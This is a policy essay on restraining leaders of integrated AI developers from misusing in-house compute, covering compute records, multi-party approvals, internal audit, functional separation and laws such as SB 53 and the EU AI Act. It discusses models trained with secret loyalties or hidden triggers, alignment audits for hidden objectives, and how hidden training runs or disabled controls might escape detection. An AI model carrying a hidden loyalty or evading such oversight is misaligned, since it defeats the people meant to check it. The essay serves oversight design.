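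Someone inside the state could also use a lab against the rest of the state. A leader with an obedient AI workforce could do without many of the people the party now relies on, including the regulators and party committee members who watch Alibaba.

Other governments can misuse AI too, and the American government also pressures its labs, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. But Anthropic could publicly refuse and sue, and other companies filed briefs in its support. A Chinese lab that refused the party would have no independent court to appeal to and little hope of support from Chinese newspapers. China's public therefore has protection against the founders only where the party's interests happen to match the public's.

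### Safety promises and what outsiders can check

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about their work, but the commitments give no outsider the power to stop a model. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted that the commitments closely resembled those developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024, which neither Alibaba nor ByteDance signed.

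By the end of 2025, neither Alibaba nor ByteDance had published anything like Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Alibaba Cloud a D− in its December 2025 safety index but did not grade ByteDance. A low grade partly reflects how little a company publishes, so it does not prove that Alibaba's internal practice is equally poor.

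Official guidance has gone further than the companies. Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, discusses the danger that AI could escape human control, but it is only advice and creates no penalties. The government included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not produce one. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures mostly do not, but the state would presumably enforce them itself.

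In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. This gives outside researchers with enough hardware an unusual opportunity to examine the model without asking Alibaba. They could look for political bias or for odd behaviour in response to certain phrases. But a well-hidden loyalty might appear only after a trigger that nobody thinks to try, and researchers can't learn anything from the released weights about models that Alibaba keeps for itself.

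Outsiders can read Alibaba's accounts, which show what it spends on data centres but not which executives use its chips or for what purpose. For ByteDance, they rely mainly on leaks, court papers and its suppliers' accounts. Chinese officials could demand both companies' usage records, but neither the public nor foreign governments would normally learn what the records showed.

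## What internal controls could do the work of an outside compute owner?

An integrated developer already has what a cloud company would use to restrain a lab: usage logs, the means to cut off chips, and staff who understand both. But it lacks people who can use the logs and cutoffs against their superiors' wishes. A firm could try to give some staff that power. One unit would keep a complete record of compute use, several people would have to approve the most dangerous work, and an audit team would report to directors instead of executives.

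The controller could still try to dismantle these safeguards, so a good test of any internal control is whether the controller could switch it off without anyone outside the company knowing.

### A complete record of compute use

Cloud companies record chip-hours for billing, and Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep similar records of their internal use. A record meant to restrain a lab would need more detail than a bill. It would list, for each job, who requested it and why, who approved it, which chips it used and for how long, and which model it produced.

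To make the last entry reliable, Forethought suggests that staff calculate a digital fingerprint of the model as soon as training ends. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the weights. Staff would keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly check the model against them. If the compute record also includes the fingerprints, an auditor who finds a model that matches none of them knows that some training is missing from the record.

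The unit that keeps the record should sit outside the lab, for example in the finance department, so that the lab's leaders do not decide its staff's pay or promotion. It also needs more than one account of what ran. It can get these from the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips), counters inside the machines, and electricity meters. The unit then has to reconcile these accounts by comparing them and explaining every difference, much as accountants compare a company's books with its bank statements. Every chip-hour the company owns has to appear as time spent on a job, idle or under repair.

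An auditor has to check idle time and repairs as closely as the jobs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. The auditor should therefore expect many chips to be idle or under repair, and needs the counters and meters to confirm that they were.

### How precise would the record have to be?

Epoch AI puts DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.58 million H100e, and notes that a lab with one million could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 at once. One per cent of DeepMind's compute is about 15,800 H100e. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak and reaches 40% of that in practice, then in a 30-day month they perform:

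15,800 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Training the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, by outside estimates. One per cent of DeepMind's compute could therefore complete a training run of that size in about 38 days.

The largest uncertainty is the size of the fleet. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, so the run could take from 24 to 60 days. The calculation also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, the run could take less than three weeks. All the chips would have to be linked closely enough to work on one model. A model of GPT-4's size is also far behind the frontier in 2026, although newer training methods produce much better models with the same number of operations.

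The table shows how long a run of this size would take if it used only the share of DeepMind's chip-hours that the auditor could not explain.

| Unexplained share of chip-hours | Time to reach 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 days |
| 1% | 38 days |
| 0.5% | 11 weeks |
| 0.1% | About 13 months |
| 0.01% | More than 10 years |

An auditor would therefore have to account for at least 99.9% of all chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of this size within a year. The scheduler's log might make this possible, because it counts whole chips. Electricity meters probably would not, because a data centre's power use also depends on the weather and on the kind of work the chips are doing.

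Meters can still expose a log that is wrong. Suppose the power reading and the log typically disagree by 2% on any one day, for harmless, random reasons. Over 38 days, most of these errors cancel out, leaving a typical error of 2 / √38, or about 0.3%. If the auditor investigated every gap larger than 0.65%, a steady 1% gap would trigger an investigation about 86% of the time. About 2% of 38-day periods would produce a false alarm, or roughly one every five years. A constant bias would not cancel out, so if a meter always read 0.5% too low, the auditor would probably miss the 1% gap.

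Checking each site separately makes discrepancies much easier to detect. A run on 15,800 H100e uses 1% of DeepMind's compute but 16% of a site with 100,000 H100e, and even a meter with a 2% error would show a discrepancy of that size within a day. The auditor should also check the total across all sites, because small gaps at each could add up.

A precise record still doesn't show whether a job's stated purpose is true, so someone has to compare the code and data of large jobs with what the lab said about them. This is manageable, because even if DeepMind had used all the compute it had at the end of 2025 to train models of GPT-4's size, it could have trained only about 950 a year, or fewer than three a day. Smaller jobs are the harder problem. Further training an existing model takes far less compute than building a new one and might be enough to change whom it serves, so a record of compute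 can't rule out a secret loyalty.

### Approval by several people

A cloud company can refuse service because it owns the machines. An integrated developer can approximate this check by programming its systems to require several people's approval before the scheduler starts a very large job or the access system opens an unrestricted model. An unrestricted model is one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests or that runs without the usual monitoring.

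Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious threat, because they may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. It therefore recommends security that binds even the most senior people. Access to an unrestricted model could require permission from several people, or be possible only through an interface that records every use. Different teams should control different stages of development, even after AI systems do most of the work, and more than one person should review all the code. Projects that use a lot of compute should need more signatures and closer review. The safest option is not to create unrestricted models.

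The people who approve a job should not all answer to the same manager. At Google, for instance, one could come from DeepMind, one from the data-centre division and one from Alphabet's audit team. The company also has to decide how many of them must agree. In the table, each approver has a 90% chance of being available on a given day and a 20% chance of agreeing to an improper request, and is assumed to decide independently. Both percentages are invented.

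| Rule | Enough approvers available today | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 6% |

Requiring all three approvers to agree gives the most protection but causes a delay on about one day in four. Letting any three of five approve nearly removes the delay but makes an improper request seven times as likely to succeed. If all the approvers fear the same superior and would give in together, an improper request has a 20% chance of succeeding under every rule.

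The software that enforces this kind of control also needs protection. If one engineer can edit the scheduler's rules, that engineer's manager can get around all the approvers, so changes to the rules should need the same approvals as the jobs. In a related argument about controlling AI systems, Kareem Ayoub, a vice-president at DeepMind, compared them to the trading algorithms that banks surrounded with fixed, checkable rules around 1990 (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Ayoub says companies can fence AI in, like banks did*). A limit in the scheduler is such a rule, but Ayoub was discussing how a company can govern its AI, not how anyone can govern the company's leaders.

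Labs have adopted some of these controls. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began requiring two people to authorise access to model weights. But its security standard was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and a chief executive has more authority than any other insider.

Approval rules are hardest to apply to everyday research. Technical staff constantly train models further, and Forethought notes that any such training could produce a model that breaks the rules. Requiring three signatures for every small experiment would halt a lab's work. Forethought suggests allowing ambiguous work by default, recording it, and later checking it against the person's official duties. That makes abuse easier to discover but does not prevent it.

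### An audit team that answers to the board

The people who keep the records and give approvals still work for executives, who may want good news. Large companies handle a similar problem in finance and compliance with internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains the role of internal audit using the Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line does the work and manages its risks. The second line advises and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in the work it examines. In an AI company, researchers and data-centre operators would form the first line, while the safety team and the unit that keeps the compute record would belong to the second. Auditors would then check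 whether the record was complete and whether approvers had actually reviewed what they signed.

Directors need this help because most of them work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives. A chief risk officer tells them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how much to trust that estimate. Schuett adds that auditors could receive warnings from employees who are afraid to tell their managers. An engineer who suspected a secret loyalty could then report it without leaking confidential information.

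The chief executive should need the independent directors' agreement to dismiss the head of audit, and those directors should also set the head's pay and budget. The FTC's 2019 order gave Facebook's privacy compliance officers similar protection from Zuckerberg.

Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Auditors who spend years alongside the same managers may also go easy on them, as in the economic models of collusion. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger controls, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. None of these studies tested whether internal audit can restrain a controlling shareholder.

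*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. An audit of a model might check whether its safety tests reflect how it behaves. An audit of systems would cover access controls, logs and the protection of weights, so it is the most relevant to the misuse of compute. An audit of decision-making checks whether the right people made decisions with the right information. It is the cheapest of the three but can be misleading on its own. In 2017, Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, yet it left a known software flaw unrepaired and hackers exploited it.

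Gomez and colleagues also compare ways of staffing the team. Employees know the company and can see its secrets without taking data outside, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to very sensitive material and may want to sell the company other services. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Such specialists may see little of the evidence themselves. In the paper's example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

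The timing of audits is a serious weakness. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, while AI developers release a major model about every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a special review takes six to eight weeks, so a five-and-a-half-week training run could finish first. Software therefore needs to check the compute record continuously, with human auditors following up on anything it flags.

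### Checks on the models

Records, approvals and audits limit what people can do with compute. Forethought also recommends limits on what models will do for those people, starting with the model specification, which describes how a developer wants its models to behave. The specification should tell models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Models used inside a company should also refuse to help its executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. If AI systems replace most of the engineers who could have refused an improper order, this rule would give the systems some of that ability to refuse.

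Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. It also requires Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only general-purpose models, and Anthropic trains some models for specialised uses that it does not cover. An executive who wanted an obedient model would need one without these rules, so the approvals for unrestricted models have to cover those specialised models too.

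Good rules are also hard to write. Safety researchers sometimes give a model a hidden goal on purpose to learn how to detect one, and a model asked to help may be unable to tell this work from a real attempt to plant one. Forethought considers letting a committee settle unclear cases, but warns that systems trained to obey a committee in everything would give it the power the rule should deny to others. It recommends testing specifications against a huge number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

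A model can also appear to follow the rules because someone trained it to hide a loyalty. Forethought therefore recommends alignment audits, which search for hidden objectives. The recommendation builds on a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. An integrated developer can give its auditors that access. However, a real culprit might hide an objective better than the researchers did, especially if the culprit had better AI systems than the auditors.

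Forethought would prefer that independent outsiders perform these audits and also have access to the training code and its editing history. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, its own staff could examine the most sensitive material while outsiders see less.

Its remaining recommendations are ways to inform people outside the lab's leadership. Developers should disclose who uses their AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. If full publication would be dangerous, the details should still go to many employees, expert bodies, officials, and legislators from all the major parties. The systems could also alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

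Forethought also wants developers to share their models' capabilities. Strategic capabilities would be widely available, cyber capabilities would go first to those who protect important systems, and research capabilities would go to employees and auditors. Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities. No small group of executives would have much better models, or much more compute to run them, than everyone else. Sharing addresses exclusive access, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from criminals and foreign spies. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing the riskiest capabilities with a few independent parties who also monitor one another's use.

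### How much of this do integrated developers do?

Schuett found in 2023 that frontier developers did not seem to have internal audit teams. Like most large listed companies, Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, but there is no public evidence that those auditors check how the AI labs use compute. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone checked AI developers' overall governance or compliance with their safety frameworks. Outside testing mostly covered specific abilities of individual models and largely missed the risks of using models internally before release.

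The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to these controls. The leaders of Google, Meta and SpaceX signed it, as did those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), it calls for internal safety controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to verify them and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

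In December, each company promised to form its team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by January 31. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as self-regulation.

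The accord resembles the Three Lines Model but addresses different dangers. As Deutscher describes them, its controls monitor models' abilities in sensitive areas such as biology, test whether the models meet safety requirements and block cyberattacks. They might not reveal that a chief executive was using the company's chips for a private project. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what counts as independence. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. A firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently also approve them.

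### Functional separation in other industries

Forethought also favours "vertical disintegration", in which separate companies control different stages of AI development. A milder measure is functional separation, which keeps two businesses under one owner but gives them separate staff, records and duties. Regulators have tried this in several industries where one company owned something its competitors needed.

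The closest precedent is BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly. BT owned the lines into most homes, and rival broadband companies had to rent them. In 2005, BT agreed with the regulator, Ofcom, to put the lines under a separate division, Openreach, to avoid a full competition inquiry. Openreach had to supply many services to rivals on the same terms and through the same systems as to BT's own retail business.

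This did not fully work. Ofcom's later review concluded that BT still had the ability and incentive to favour itself. In March 2017 BT agreed to a stronger separation, and later that month Ofcom fined it £42 million because Openreach had wrongly cut the compensation it paid rivals for late installations. Ofcom's *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017) describes Openreach as a distinct company with its own staff, management and strategy, although BT still owns it. Ofcom set up a unit to monitor both companies.

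The unit's findings have become more favourable over time. Its first report, *Delivering a more independent Openreach*, covered the year to March 2019 and found real progress, but also found that Openreach's strategy needed to become more independent. The 2023 report found the arrangements well embedded, with occasional breaches after staff changed or new systems arrived. In September 2025 the unit again found them well established, according to Ofcom's *The Openreach Monitoring Unit*. Keeping Openreach and BT apart still takes continual work. BT surveys staff on whether they still have the commitments in mind, and in 2024–25 it had to change the rules on separate computer systems as more systems moved to the cloud.

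American energy companies posed a similar problem. Some owned gas pipelines or power lines and also traded the energy that flowed through them, so they could tip off their own traders about spare capacity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued standards of conduct for gas in 1988 and for electricity in 1996. The standards require transmission staff and traders to work independently and forbid anyone to pass the traders confidential transmission information, even through a third person. If such information leaks, the company generally has to publish it. FERC can audit companies and fine them more than $1 million a day for each violation.

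In 1999 FERC concluded that separating functions inside a utility might not prevent discrimination, and encouraged utilities to hand the operation of their grids to independent regional bodies. In 2003 the pipeline company Transco agreed to pay $20 million over its dealings with a trading affiliate. The rules could also become too broad. FERC extended them to more affiliates, also in 2003, but a court struck down the extension for gas pipelines in 2006 because FERC had too little evidence of abuse. In 2008 FERC simplified the rules, which now apply based on what each employee does instead of which affiliate employs them.

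British banks separate their businesses for a different reason, to protect ordinary customers' deposits from losses in investment banking. Since 2019 the largest have had to keep those deposits in a ring-fenced bank, a subsidiary with its own board and capital. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, enforces the rules. According to EY's *Reshaping the ring fence* (2026), independent reviewers in 2022 recommended keeping the rules with minor changes but expected their benefits to shrink over time.

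The government has since moved to loosen the rules for banks. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, published in May 2026, keeps the foundations of the ring fence but proposes an allowance that could make up to £80 billion of new financing available. Some banks had argued that newer protections made the ring fence redundant, and critics said it held back lending. Barclays was the only one of the five ring-fenced groups to oppose major reform, according to London South East. The PRA also wants to let banks share IT and data processing more freely across the ring fence, Retail Banker International reports. Letting an AI developer share computers in a similar way would defeat most of the purpose of separation, which is to control those computers.

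Alphabet could copy Openreach by moving its data centres into a subsidiary with its own directors. DeepMind would then order compute under the same contract terms as Anthropic, and the subsidiary would keep the same billing records and apply the same acceptable-use rules for both. Google Cloud already has the outside customers and billing systems that this would require.

But the precedents deal with an easier problem. BT's rivals noticed when Openreach treated them badly, and could complain to Ofcom. Anthropic would notice if Google delivered its chips late, but it can't tell whether Google's leaders are misusing DeepMind. Energy and telecoms regulators were also trying to stop the owner from favouring one division over outsiders, whereas an AI developer's controller might want to misuse both divisions and could give each the same order. Outside enforcement helped the separations last, and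 an internal reorganisation at Alphabet would have none unless a regulator took on the job.

### Could the controller switch the controls off unnoticed?

| Control | How the controller could end it | Would outsiders know? | What would make it visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute record | Order the unit to stop or leave jobs out | No | Sending a daily fingerprint of the record, with total chip-hours, to an outside body |
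| Approval by several people | Replace the approvers or change the software | No | Giving one of the required approvals to someone outside the firm |
| Independent head of audit | Replace the directors who protect the post | They would see the directors leave, but perhaps not the head of audit | Announcing any dismissal, with a statement from the person dismissed |
| Rules in model specifications | Train an internal model without them | No | Letting outside auditors test internal models |
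| Audits for secret loyalties | Refuse access to the model or its data | Only if the auditors may say so | A contract that lets auditors publish a refusal |
| Shared capabilities | Stop sharing, or never reveal a new model | They would notice lost access, but not a model they had never heard of | Matching the models shared against the compute record |
| Functional separation | Give both units the same order | Only if a regulator or customer can see the effects | Regular inspection by an outside body |

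Most of these controls can't do the work of an outside compute owner if they exist only inside the company, but some could with little added burden. For example, the company could send an outsider a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its compute record, which reveals nothing about the work. If an auditor later inspects the full record, the fingerprint shows whether anyone has changed it since, and a missing day would be a warning. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the original entries were true, so someone independent would still have to compare the record with the meters.

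Requiring approval from someone outside the company comes closest to replacing a cloud provider's power to refuse. If a large training run needs a key held by someone the company's controller cannot dismiss, the controller has to persuade that person or break the system, and breaking it would involve engineers who might tell others. The keyholder could also delay legitimate work, so firms are unlikely to offer this arrangement unless they are required to.

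The rule for dismissing the head of audit has a precedent in accounting. When an American listed company changes its outside auditor, it must announce the change within four business days, disclose certain recent disagreements, and ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the company's account is accurate. No similar rule covers the head of internal audit, but a company could write one into its bylaws. At Meta or SpaceX, the controller could later vote to repeal it, though investors would see the repeal.

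Visibility helps only if somebody responds. Google publicly removed its ban on AI weapons work, and nobody outside stopped it. Forethought replies in part that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and controls that would expose an attempt might keep that opportunity from arising. Forethought also expects well-justified controls that impose little burden to last longer, because a leader has no respectable excuse for removing them.

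### The costs in speed, secrecy and money

Labs are likely to resent delay more than any other burden of these controls. If a run on 100,000 H100e had to wait three days for approval and the chips stood idle, the lost time would be worth about $10 million at Epoch AI's price of $1.34 per chip-hour. A lab could avoid most of that loss by asking early or by giving the chips other work in the meantime. Audits could cause longer delays. Schuett notes OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and thinks internal auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. The staff who answer auditors' questions are often the safety researchers and engineers whose work matters most, so very frequent audits could reduce safety as well as speed.

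The risk to the company's secrets is harder to estimate. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty in a model need its weights, code and training data, and each additional person with access could leak or steal them. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, for limited periods, in secure rooms on the company's premises. These measures reduce the risk of theft but leave the company in control of what the auditors see.

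Money is the least of the three. A team of 100 people at $500,000 each, an invented but generous figure, would cost $50 million a year. That is 0.3% of the $16.8 billion Alphabet spent in 2025 on a budget item that is mostly shared AI research. Continuous auditing also needs expensive software at the start, but the company already has the counters, meters and logs because it needs them to run its data centres. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the greater sacrifice would be made by the people in control, who would have to give up some of their freedom over how the machines are used.

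## What can the law and outside auditors add?

The people who control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX could dismantle most safeguards inside their companies. A law could forbid that, and outside auditors could report whether the companies obeyed. But researchers and officials first designed rules on computing power for cloud companies that serve outside customers, and a company that supplies its own AI lab has no such customer to report.

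### Rules written for customers

Egan and Heim based their 2023 proposal on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients. A cloud company would identify anyone who rented more than a set amount of compute, and report customers who matched a government profile of high risk to the US Department of Commerce. Taken literally, the scheme would make Google report on Anthropic but not on its own lab, DeepMind. Egan and Heim wanted to leave room for in-house compute above the threshold, but thought this needed more research. A year later, Heim and colleagues were firmer, and wanted providers to record and check both domestic and foreign customers working at frontier scale.

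The US executive order of October 2023 partly closed the gap. It told companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, whether they rented it out or kept it. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision:

10<sup>20</sup> / (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 101,000 chips

SpaceX's Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, would have qualified. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been too small to qualify, but the order would still have covered the 90-day training run described earlier because that run exceeds the separate threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

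The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry out the order. The first, in January 2024, would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The second, in September 2024, would have made American developers and cluster owners, including those that used only their own machines, report every three months. The department had finished neither rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Like the first proposal, the department's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres concerns customers, in this case Chinese ones.

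A cluster report gives the size and location of the machines but not what they are used for. A chip registry, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed in 2024, would help inspectors check that use. Makers and sellers would report who received each advanced chip, so an inspector would know how many chips a firm's compute record should cover. If the registry showed that Google owned 4.98 million H100e and Google's record accounted for 4.90 million, the missing 80,000 would be more than enough for the 60,000-chip run.

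Licences for compute providers would go further. The government could let a firm operate very large clusters only if it kept complete records of internal jobs, admitted inspectors and protected staff who dealt with the inspectors. A threat to withdraw Google's licence would be hard to believe, because withdrawing it would also shut down Search, YouTube and the chips Anthropic rents. A regulator would need a narrower power, such as halting one training run or barring the lab from one cluster.

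### Four sets of rules

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the developers of AI models rather than the owners of compute. These rules can apply even when there is no outside cloud customer, because a company like DeepMind is a developer no matter who owns its chips. The table shows how far the main rules apply to an integrated firm.

| Rules | Internal deployment | Compute use | Senior executives |
|---|---|---|---|
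| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, through a published framework and confidential summaries | Only as a threshold for coverage | Staff can report them anonymously |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, in much the same way | Only as a threshold for coverage | The company must name certain owners |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI, since August 2025 | Partly | The developer documents the compute used to train each model | The code of practice covers insider threats and board oversight |
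| White House Accord of September 2026 | Controls during training and deployment | No | A board committee receives the auditors' findings |

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the framework must cover internal use. They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. But the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so Google would not have to publish a report for a model it kept for itself.

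The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does this every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

The law's definitions mostly exclude the misuse that an outside compute owner is supposed to prevent. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a chief executive used an obedient AI workforce to take over a ministry, the takeover could fall outside this definition because he or she would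 be overseeing the AI closely and might injure nobody. Tampering with a model's weights counts as an incident only if it is unauthorised and leads to death or injury, and a chief executive can usually authorise it.

A developer also breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million, reduced from $10 million before the bill passed. In 2025, Alphabet spent about $1 million every half hour on a budget item that is mostly shared AI research.

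New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to resemble California's law, but with a stronger regulator. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the US law firm DWT, describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charge the largest developers for its running costs. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They need the office's agreement to send fewer summaries of internal risks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

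Large developers must also file a statement with the New York office that identifies certain owners, and renew it every two years or when ownership changes. This adds little for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, whose owners are already publicly known. The office's power to write rules could matter more. For instance, the office might ask for evidence of who can use an unreleased model, although its rules must serve the purposes of an act that uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

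The federal government may challenge both state laws. An executive order requires federal agencies to contest state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT considers these two prime targets.

The European Union's AI Act requires more information about compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It must also document the compute, time and energy that training took. DWT (2025) notes that the EU has developers report to regulators, whereas California relies partly on public disclosure. The Commission can demand access to a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which for Alphabet would be about $12 billion.

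These duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The act exempts research and development before that point, and its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that affect neither customers nor anyone's rights. The duties therefore cover a model behind Google's products, but might not cover one kept for an executive's private use.

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice gives more detail. It asks developers to protect unreleased models from insiders, give the board clear responsibility for risk and, in most cases, use independent evaluators before release. The risks it names are weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Developers must also look for other serious risks. They could count a leader's misuse of a model as one, but the code does not require them to. Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI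 signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### The White House Accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord's internal controls should operate during training as well as deployment. This could let auditors see unreleased models, but the controls don't cover who commands the models or how the company divides its compute.

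According to Stan, the six signatories have promised to announce a roadmap for the technical controls by December 31, when they are also due to have hired their auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the voluntary Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The Accord's text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

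Mark Zuckerberg, one of the people the Accord should restrain, helped to write it. He began thinking about a pledge at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The companies that host most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work are therefore partly outside the arrangement.

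The Accord's board committee also has a weakness at companies controlled by one person. Zuckerberg can replace the directors who hear from Meta's auditors, and Musk can do the same at SpaceX. The 2019 Facebook order protected its privacy committee with a supermajority rule and required the assessor to send its findings to a regulator, but the Accord has neither safeguard.

### Whom an auditor works for

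Financial auditing shows how the law can make auditors more independent of the companies that pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, requires independent directors rather than management to hire the auditor, and makes the partner in charge hand over the audit after five years. It also created a board that inspects auditors.

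None of these rules yet applies to audits of AI safety. Desai points out that an evaluator could agree to examine only a few safeguards, find them adequate and leave customers thinking the whole system was safe. Desai proposes that evaluators disclose their business ties to the developer, use defined criteria, state what they left out and have their own work independently reviewed.

For the misuse of compute, the scope of the audit matters most. An auditor would have to reconcile the company's chip-hours, ask who approved the largest jobs and test models that only insiders use. The Accord apparently allows the company to leave all of this out of the audit. A law could set the scope, and a regulator could choose or at least approve the auditor.

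Even well-regulated auditors miss a lot. In 2023, American inspectors found serious shortcomings in 46% of the financial audits they examined, usually because the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Auditors who check AI models for secret loyalties have only a few experiments to draw on, instead of a century of accounting practice.

### Protecting the people who notice

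Employees may notice problems that auditors miss. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents as part of their job when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state or to someone in authority at the company. A large developer must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reports. It must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but must withhold a report from anyone accused in it. That exception is one of the few provisions in these laws written to address wrongdoing by a company's leaders.

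The law protects only employees who work on safety incidents, which probably excludes the data-centre engineer who notices an unexplained computing job. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees, but only when they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law, and training a model to favour its maker's chief executive may not break one.

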